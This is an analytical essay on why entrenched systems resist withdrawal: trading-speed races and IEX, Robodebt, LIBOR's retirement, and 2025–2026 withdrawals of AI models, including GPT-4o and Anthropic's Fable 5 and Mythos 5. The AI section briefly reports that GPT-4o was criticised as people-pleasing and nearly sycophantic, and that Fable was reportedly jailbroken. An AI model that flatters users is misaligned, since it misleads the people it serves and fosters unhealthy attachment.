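Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price. Suppose again that a share's price rises to $10.01 while a market maker's old offer to sell at $10.00 is still waiting. The market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, the traders who want the shares have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up towards $10.01, and most of the extra cent goes to the market maker. Being 5 millionths of a second faster helps only if the news arrives in the last 5 millionths of a second before the auction, which would happen about one time in 20,000.

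In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers would offer more shares if they no longer feared losing races. That is plausible, but batching might not have helped on 6 May 2010, when many firms withdrew because they did not trust their data.

Exchanges have a financial reason to leave things as they are. They compete hard on trading fees and earn their money from selling data and fast connections, as Eric Budish describes in the a16z crypto talk *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*. Firms would pay much less for fast connections if speed gave them no advantage. An exchange that removed that advantage on its own might attract investors at first, but if the idea succeeded, its rivals could copy it, and the exchange would be left with its old share of a business in which nobody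 could charge much for speed.

The 2005 trading rules are another obstacle. Other exchanges must respect a quote only if it is available "immediately and automatically". For shares, the SEC has accepted that a delay of 350 millionths of a second meets this requirement. A tenth of a second is nearly 300 times as long, so an exchange that held auctions might lose the protection that brings it orders.

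### The fight over a very short delay

IEX, the exchange that uses the 350-microsecond delay, opened in 2016 and aims to protect slower traders without giving up continuous trading. Every incoming order goes through a 38-mile coil of cable, but price information from other exchanges bypasses the coil, which gives IEX a short head start. When its software predicts that the best price elsewhere is about to move against a protected order, IEX changes that order's price, usually by a cent, before a fast trader's order can get through the coil.

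In 2020 the SEC let IEX offer this protection, called D-Limit, on publicly visible orders. Citadel Securities sued, arguing that the software would catch ordinary bursts of trading, including trades for small investors, and that the rule discriminated unfairly against traders who accept other people's quotes. The New York Stock Exchange and others supported Citadel in court. Bloomberg News' *Citadel Securities and SEC Battle Over Microseconds in IEX Case* reports that at the hearing, Walker suggested to Citadel's lawyer that Citadel was the one asking a government agency to stop a private business.

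IEX won mainly on evidence that 24 per cent of the trading against its visible orders happened during the 0.007 per cent of the trading day, about 1.6 seconds, when its software predicted a price change. Walker thought this required either incredible luck or equipment that could time orders to the microsecond. The court had to decide only whether the SEC had acted reasonably, not whether D-Limit was the best remedy.

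The SEC has been stricter with other attempts. It rejected the exchange Cboe EDGA's plan to impose a delay of four thousandths of a second on traders who accept quotes, while letting market makers change their quotes without delay. Cboe had produced no evidence of latency arbitrage on its exchange, and the advantage to market makers would have lasted all day. The decision was sensible on its own terms, but it means that anyone who wants to slow the race has to show that the change is narrow and fair, whereas the exchanges inherited continuous trading and can keep it without comparable evidence.

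In September 2025 the SEC approved a new IEX options exchange with the same delay. Citadel sued again, and its lawyer Eugene Scalia told the appeals court that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants" (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny*, 2026). He had a point, because the software cancels or reprices a market maker's quote when a price change would make the quote lose money, but not when the change would make it more profitable. On 29 May 2026 Rosenbaum still upheld the approval, because market makers have to keep quoting prices on a huge number of options and the SEC could reasonably expect protecting market makers to benefit other investors.

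IEX had no trading figures this time because its options exchange had not opened. The court relied partly on the SEC's experience and partly on letters from market makers. One said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce these losses but still had them. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. IEX also cited figures showing that options spreads had almost doubled in ten years while the number of market makers fell. These firms all stood to gain from the new exchange, and faster rivals may not be the only reason spreads widened. But Citadel offered no evidence that the problem didn't exist. Three options exchanges that would have to compete with IEX sided with Citadel.

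IEX's success in court has not made it large. After nearly a decade it had about 3 per cent of American share trading.

### Escape among many operators

Trading firms still control their machines, which race because their owners want to win. The exchanges are also in control, as they choose their matching rules and make money from the result. But none of them intended the combined outcome, in which several firms pay for equipment that mostly cancels out their rivals' equipment. With Facebook and Google, investigators could look for intentions in a single company's emails, but a trading firm's emails would show only a reasonable decision to buy a faster connection.

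Each firm can see the waste, but it persists because any firm that stopped on its own would lose its share of the races. In that respect, the competition for speed fits the definition of escape. But the firms are trapped only as long as exchanges reward arriving first, and the SEC has authority over the exchanges. It has not tried to make them all hold auctions, so it is too early to say that the market has escaped its overseer. Investors' dependence on market makers' programs would be a weak excuse for not trying, because those programs would go on quoting prices under an auction rule.

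The race has lasted partly because few people have a reason to object. Latency arbitrage is legal, and an investor who loses 53 pence on a £10,000 trade will never notice. The firms and exchanges that collect the money have far more at stake, and they can afford to go to court.

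## Two systems that were withdrawn: Australia's Robodebt and the LIBOR interest rate

Regulators have mostly left the race for trading speed alone, but governments ended two other entrenched systems. The Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to tell hundreds of thousands of people to repay welfare benefits, often when they owed nothing. The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a set of interest rates that banks estimated daily and that lenders and traders worldwide wrote into their contracts.

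The two cases show the difference between political defence and economic dependence. Australian ministers and officials defended Robodebt for years, although hardly anyone outside the government relied on it. Few people defended LIBOR after traders were caught trying to manipulate it, but the financial system depended on it too heavily for it to be stopped overnight.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

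Most Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they are short of money. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. Employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker, usually as one total for a long period.

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years. Each year it selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, and an officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. In its May 2015 budget, the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three earlier years with as little staff work as possible. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of a later public inquiry, which is the source of this account.

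Recipients got a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not, the software used income averaging, which divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated each share as the person's actual earnings for that fortnight.

To use invented figures, suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and gets a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software divides it by 26.

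| Per fortnight | Half-year in work | Half-year on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the person received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due according to the software | No claim made | A$100 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$5,850. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the debt to A$6,435. The worker reported everything correctly but now has to repay 90 per cent of the benefits.

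The software would have got this case right if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers were allowed to report a whole financial year. Exact dates would not have been enough for casual workers, whose pay goes up and down. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, wrote in The Conversation that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. According to the ANU Reporter, Whiteford had warned about the problem in 2017 and recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

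Answering the letter did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's total, which was correct, but were not warned that the software would then average it. Others never saw the letter because they had moved. The debts went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to charge 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those the online scheme had dealt with.

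### The warnings and the defence

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

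Within two weeks, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. The officials who wrote it had left out averaging and claimed that income would be assessed as before. Asking Parliament for a law would have meant retrospectively changing the rules under which people had received their benefits, which would certainly have met opposition. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

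The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined who was responsible for the omission. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at the other department while they were preparing the proposal. It cleared Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, of corrupt conduct.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January the newspapers were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors. One story was about a young man's suicide. The national body for welfare charities had already written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging.

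Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, thought the government should have dropped the scheme or drastically changed it at that point. Instead ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving, and the government attacked people who complained in the media. Social Services got a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who said officials could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court case.

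The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was already asking whether Robodebt was legal. Officials handed over the 2014 legal advice only when pressed, and falsely said that the department had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules met the legal requirements. Ministers and officials then cited this report against journalists, academics, opposition politicians and a critical Senate committee. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

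Officials also had to get round a tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions. By the end of May 2017 its members had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases. The department could have appealed to get a ruling that applied to everyone, but it corrected the individual debts and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so most people with the same problem could not find out that others had won. In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible. Officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

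### The court case and the bill

Deanna Amato learned that she had a Robodebt of A$2,754 when Centrelink put her A$1,709 tax refund towards it. InnovationAus reported that Centrelink had been sending letters to her old address. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019.

The government had already tried to avoid a ruling in a similar case by recalculating the applicant's debt as zero. In September it wiped Amato's debt too, but the case went on. The same month the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. It then conceded that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, and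 agreed to pay Amato A$92 in interest. In orders quoted by Information Age, the court called the conclusion that Amato owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. On the day the class action was due to go to trial, it also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle the case.

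Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. After a change of government in 2022, Holmes's royal commission, which had the power to demand documents, obtained evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. She found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In July 2023 she described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

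The claimants used the new evidence to challenge the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set out A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. The court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, by which time about 125,000 people had registered for a share. People who had repaid an averaged debt could expect a fixed payment of roughly A$750 to A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which might bring more for illness or distress. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who chose an assessment are likely to start in mid-2028.

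The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure is almost exactly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes about A$1 billion in debts that nobody had paid. The government has refunded or agreed to pay about A$1.4 billion. More than half of that is money it should never have collected, and the other A$660 million or so is a real loss, on top of what it spent running the scheme.

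### Defence without dependence

If Robodebt had stopped in January 2017, no member of the public would have lost a service. The people most attached to it were ministers who had promised savings and officials who had promised the scheme would deliver them. Even so, it saved less than expected, because the department had overestimated the debts and had to hire many temporary staff when the online system failed.

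Robodebt is therefore a poor example of a system escaping its operators' intentions. Cost explains little of the delay in ending it, since stopping early would have been cheaper than carrying on, though it would have embarrassed people with authority over the scheme. Officials left income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and misled the Ombudsman, so the overseers who might have stopped the scheme did not get an honest account. Tribunal members who understood the fault could only cancel one debt at a time.

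The defence also worked because many Australians were used to hearing welfare recipients described as cheats. Morrison had promised in 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Holmes found that welfare fraud was tiny, and said politicians of both main parties had encouraged people to think otherwise. This belief made it harder for recipients to persuade people that the department had got the sums wrong.

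The government stopped using averaging as sole proof within about two months of giving up its legal position. It needed no new technology, since staff already knew how to ask for payslips and contact employers. This fits the prediction that a system with few dependants is easy to withdraw, but it also shows that operators can keep such a system going for years if they control what its overseers know.

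The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, a body to audit them, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. An auditor with access to the rules could have quickly spotted the division by 26. Services Australia says the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

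### How LIBOR set other people's interest

LIBOR was based on estimates from a group of large banks of the interest they would pay to borrow from other banks that day without putting up security. An administrator discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. There were 35 rates, covering five currencies and seven lengths of loan, from overnight to a year.

Lenders used these rates so that their income would follow the cost of borrowing. A company might borrow $100 million at three-month LIBOR plus 2 percentage points. If LIBOR was 3 per cent, the company paid 5 per cent a year, or $1.25 million for the quarter, and the rate was then reset. Mortgages, student loans and bonds worked similarly. Traders also used LIBOR in interest-rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate on a nominal sum and the other pays a variable rate.

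A trader at one of these banks might hold swaps that would gain from a slightly lower LIBOR, and could ask the colleague who submitted the bank's estimate to lower it. Suppose eight banks submit 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.07 per cent. The administrator drops the two highest and two lowest and gets an average of 3.035. If the bank at 3.07 submits 3.00 instead, the average falls to 3.025. The administrator discards the false estimate, but it still changes which honest estimates go into the average. On $10 billion of swaps, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over three months.

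Some banks also had a motive to submit low estimates during the 2008 financial crisis, because reporting high borrowing costs would have made them look weak. Authorities fined banks billions of dollars for trying to manipulate the rate (Jones, 2017, *Britain to scrap Libor rate benchmark from end-2021*, Reuters).

According to Mondaq, a British government review in 2012 recommended reforming LIBOR instead of replacing it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, began supervising it the next year. Better supervision could deal with dishonest estimates, but banks had largely stopped lending to each other in this way, so even an honest employee was often estimating the interest rate on a loan that nobody was making. New rules required banks to use real transactions where they existed, but for most submissions there were too few.

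### Why regulators could not simply stop it

Estimates of the total value of contracts that used LIBOR range from $350 trillion (Jones, 2017) to $400 trillion (Bank of England, *The end of LIBOR*, 2024). Most of this was the nominal value of derivatives, which the parties do not exchange, so the amount at risk was much smaller. The dollar version alone accounted for about $200 trillion, ten times the annual output of the United States, according to the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC, 2023), which the Federal Reserve had set up to find a replacement.

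The contracts had instructions for a day or two without LIBOR, but hardly any had workable instructions for its permanent end.

| Contract | Instruction if LIBOR was missing | Likely result if it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Ask several banks for quotes | Banks refuse, and nobody knows what to pay |
| Business loans | Ask for quotes, then use a bank's standard lending rate | Borrowers suddenly pay much more |
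| Floating-rate bonds | Ask for quotes, then keep using the last LIBOR | The changing rate becomes a fixed one |
| Adjustable-rate mortgages | The lender picks another rate | Disputes over the margin added to it |

A $1 million bond might pay LIBOR plus 1 percentage point. If LIBOR was last published at 0.2 per cent and market rates then rose to 5 per cent, the investor would keep getting $12,000 a year instead of about $60,000. Changing the terms of an American bond generally required every holder's consent, which was often impossible to get. Ending LIBOR abruptly would have caused an enormous number of disputes over who owed what.

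LIBOR from about 2013 to 2017 fits the definition of escape better than any other case so far. It was supposed to measure what banks paid to borrow, but regulators knew that it mostly measured opinion. They kept it going because stopping would have cost too much. The FCA even worked hard to persuade banks that wanted to leave the panel to stay. The manipulation does not fit the definition, because the traders responsible were getting what they wanted.

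### How regulators retired it

The regulators first looked for a replacement for LIBOR. The American committee began work in 2014 and wanted a rate based on a large market that would stay busy in a crisis. In June 2017 it chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. The New York Fed started publishing it in April 2018. Other countries had similar committees for their own currencies. Firms showed little interest at first, because they saw the new rates as insurance against something that would probably never happen.

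That changed on 27 July 2017, when Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, set a date in *The future of LIBOR* (Bailey, 2017). He revealed how hard the regulator had been working to keep banks on the panel. The banks had agreed to stay until the end of 2021, and Bailey would not promise that LIBOR would exist after that. Firms now had more than four years to prepare.

A deadline helps firms escape the kind of lock-in described earlier with technologies A and B. A bank that dropped LIBOR alone in 2016 would have had few firms to trade with, so it made sense to wait. Once each firm expected the others to move by a certain date, waiting became riskier than switching. But the announcement alone was not enough. Many firms kept signing LIBOR contracts, and American regulators eventually told the banks they supervised to stop writing new dollar ones by the end of 2021.

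Old contracts took longer to convert. In October 2020 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, published a protocol that let firms add a fallback clause to their existing contracts. If two firms both signed it, they did not have to renegotiate each swap between them. The clause named a replacement rate and added a margin, because lending overnight against government bonds is safer than unsecured lending to a bank and normally earns less. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many derivatives, converted their contracts in bulk.

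The American committee drafted a law for contracts that nobody could amend. New York adopted a version in April 2021, and Congress passed one for the whole country in March 2022. The federal law inserted a replacement rate into contracts that were governed by American law and had no workable fallback. Legislators rarely rewrite private contracts, but the alternative was to leave thousands of courts to do it one contract at a time.

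Britain also used a temporary substitute. From January 2022, the FCA required the administrator to publish some sterling rates calculated by formula, without estimates from banks, and it later did the same for dollar rates. FX News Group's *FCA announces decision on synthetic USD LIBOR* describes these "synthetic" rates as intended only for old contracts. The FCA banned new use of the dollar version from the start and announced when each rate would end, so that nobody could treat the substitute as permanent.

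The banks' dollar LIBOR panel ran until 30 June 2023, eighteen months past the original date, and the last synthetic dollar rates appeared on 30 September 2024. But regulators set the new dates well ahead and kept to them, whereas TikTok stayed open through repeated extensions. LIBOR disappeared completely, which Sovacool and colleagues thought rarely happens to fully established systems.

### What each withdrawal took

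LIBOR's retirement took a little over seven years from Bailey's speech and almost ten from the first meeting of the American committee. The decision came fairly early, and carrying it out took most of that time. Robodebt lasted about four years in all. The government took almost three of those years to admit a fault that newspapers had already reported, but then stopped the scheme in about two months.

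Nobody has published the full cost of that work. The ARRC refers to billions of dollars and millions of hours in the private sector, and its working groups involved more than 400 firms and organisations. The expense was bearable when spread across a market of this size, and the planned end avoided serious disruption. Robodebt's cost came mostly from delay, because every extra month the government collected more money that it later had to return and caused more harm that it later had to compensate.

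LIBOR's users needed a reference rate, but another rate could replace it, much as American households needed electricity but not from a particular company's generators. The banks that produced LIBOR were also glad to be rid of it, because providing estimates earned them little and exposed them to fines. Regulators therefore had a huge practical problem but not much of a political one, whereas the Australian government had the opposite difficulty with Robodebt.

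Some lenders missed LIBOR's response to crises. When banks had to pay more to borrow, LIBOR rose, and so did the interest they earned on loans. SOFR barely reflects this risk, so several companies offered "credit-sensitive" alternatives. The FCA warned against them, and an international body of securities regulators concluded in July 2023 that the markets behind them were too thin, as LIBOR's had been.

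The world now depends on LIBOR's replacements. The New York Fed calls SOFR the dominant dollar benchmark. SOFR is based on actual borrowing, so it is much harder to fake, but a version called Term SOFR needs more care. Businesses like Term SOFR because it lets them know at the start of a quarter what they will owe at the end. Its administrator calculates it from the prices of SOFR derivatives. If too many contracts used Term SOFR and too few people traded those derivatives, a small market would again set the interest on a very large one. The American committee therefore recommended keeping Term SOFR mainly to business loans, and the administrator wrote the limits into its licences.

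The committee also urged firms to prepare now for the end of SOFR, even though nobody expects it to end. Under the industry's standard terms, a derivative would switch to whatever rate the Federal Reserve recommended. If that rate were unavailable, the derivative would use another overnight rate based on bank borrowing or, failing that, the Federal Reserve's own target rate.

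## Attempts to withdraw AI models that people were using, 2025 and 2026

LIBOR's regulators gave its users more than four years to prepare for its end, but the attempts to withdraw AI models in 2025 and 2026 happened much faster. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed a model called GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back within a day, and retired it for good six months later. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, which returned in less than three weeks.

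### Losing one model and losing all of them

In this section, an AI model is the trained software that produces a chatbot's answers. Companies release new models every few months, and a customer who loses access to one can usually switch to another.

Suppose a security team finds 100 software flaws a week with its favourite model, 90 with the next best and 30 with no AI at all. These invented figures give the following results over two weeks:

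| What happens | Flaws found | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The team keeps its favourite model | 200 | 0 |
| The favourite goes, and the team switches at once | 180 | 20 |
| The favourite goes, and switching takes a week | 120 | 80 |
| Every AI model goes | 60 | 140 |

This team depends heavily on having some AI model but only slightly on having its favourite, unless it has built software around that model and needs time to change it. The week's delay sets the team back by 60 flaws, three times as many as using a slightly worse model for the whole fortnight. So withdrawing a model without notice can make people look much more dependent on it than they would be after a month.

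The example leaves out people who like a particular model for its own sake. A more capable replacement may not console them.

### GPT-4o and the people who missed it

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers.

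OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move important work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Advance notice would have given them time to move their work, but it would not have addressed their preference for GPT-4o.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to GPT-4o, and describes its style as people-pleasing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls that critics had found one version so agreeable that it was almost sycophantic, and reports that users who protested against its final retirement disliked its successor's colder personality. The traits the critics disliked clearly overlapped with those the protesters missed, though they were probably not identical, since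 a model can be warm without flattering anyone. So although the protests are good evidence that people would miss GPT-4o, they only weakly support the claim that it was good for them.

Unlike TikTok, GPT-4o was equally useful to each person however many others used it, so people could stop using it individually, and most did.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share was low partly because OpenAI had made the model available only to subscribers, and it leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o once or twice a week.

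This time the retirement went ahead despite more protests. Users had two weeks' notice and a replacement closer to what they had asked for, and there were far fewer of them. It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. On 11 March it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), although it had shaped that model partly around the complaints of GPT-4o's admirers.

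OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o after a six-month delay, so the model did not escape the company's intentions. Some of its character may have survived, however, because OpenAI said the protests had directly influenced later models. The company wrote about making those models warmer but did not mention flattery.

### The order to stop using Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model in the American military's classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic*. For a brief period, any work in those systems that depended on AI therefore depended on Claude.

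Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for autonomous killing or for mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses by 27 February, and it refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote in a post quoted in CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*.

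But Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's technology because it was already built into military platforms (PBS). Hegseth said Anthropic would hand its services over to another provider during that time (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that the officials' complaints contradicted each other. The Pentagon's spokesman had said a day earlier that Anthropic's refusal was "jeopardizing critical military operations", and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

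The six months are better evidence of dependence than anything the officials said, because Trump wanted the break to look easy and still had to allow time for it. But six months is not very long, and a replacement was available. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the next day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Nobody in the government proposed doing the work without AI. Hegseth objected to Anthropic's limits on how the military could use its AI.

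On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these details in its summary of the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth had at first announced that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the restriction that the court eventually upheld covers their use of Claude for Pentagon work.

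Because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, Anthropic (2026) had to challenge it in two courts, which disagreed:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocked one designation and the wider government ban while the case went on |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled the first designation unlawful |
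| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 |

In April the appeals court in Washington compared the harm to Anthropic with the harm of judges interfering in how the military obtains AI. MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026) quotes the court describing the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Unlike Judge Mehta in the Google case, the judges saw only one firm with much to lose.

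Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had violated the constitution by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. This suggests that some officials still wanted Claude, though they may have considered it the best product available without being unable to do without it. The September ruling (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026) left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude, but did not settle how difficult Claude had been to replace, which is what matters for measuring dependence.

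### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find software weaknesses before attackers did. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that people could jailbreak Fable, meaning get round its safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

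At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing two Anthropic models. The company could not check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

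Security teams lost the most. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes companies using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. Some allied governments also lost access, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up, sued the government, saying Fable was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Fable had been public for just over three days (Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*), which is very little time to become dependent on it.

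On 14 June more than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". In the same letter, they described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and listed others with similar abilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, according to SC Media. Both claims can be true, but the second weakens the first. If other models were nearly as good, the order did little for security, but it also did little harm to anyone who could switch.

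Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June that businesses, public agencies and researchers had "come to rely on these technologies", meaning advanced AI in general (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their point about reliance was fair, but it was an argument against a much bigger ban than Lutnick's order, which had removed two models out of dozens.

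### Why the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos again. He wrote in a letter that day that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned on 1 July.

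Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller program that screens requests, which blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. By the company's own account, the fix removed little danger, because every other model Anthropic tested could produce the one working demonstration of an attack in the original report.

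The administration had complained less about that demonstration than about Anthropic's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning. If that was the main complaint, the government wanted cooperation and lifted the controls once Anthropic cooperated. Anthropic had reasons to give way besides its lost customers. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

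The order was also legally weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It was also doubtful that Anthropic exported anything by answering a user's question, since the user never obtained the model. Legion raised some of these objections in its lawsuit on 23 June, three days before Lutnick began to relent. No public evidence connects the two events.

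*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay published by Foreign Policy in Focus, offers another explanation, arguing that the control was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. This is nearly the opposite of dependence, where a government restores a system because people cannot replace it.

Anthropic's concessions best explain when the controls ended, since both sides described the concessions and the controls ended as soon as they agreed on them. Dependence may have made officials hurry. Officials restored Mythos first to organisations that defend important software, but these were also the users they trusted most. Those organisations included federal agencies, although Trump had said four months earlier that the government did not need Anthropic's technology.

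### What the government and customers did next

The government had more control over AI models after the episode. An executive order of 2 June expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials agreed in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the government now in effect licenses advanced models. The Center is a critic of Trump, but OpenAI's own announcement supports Conner's argument.

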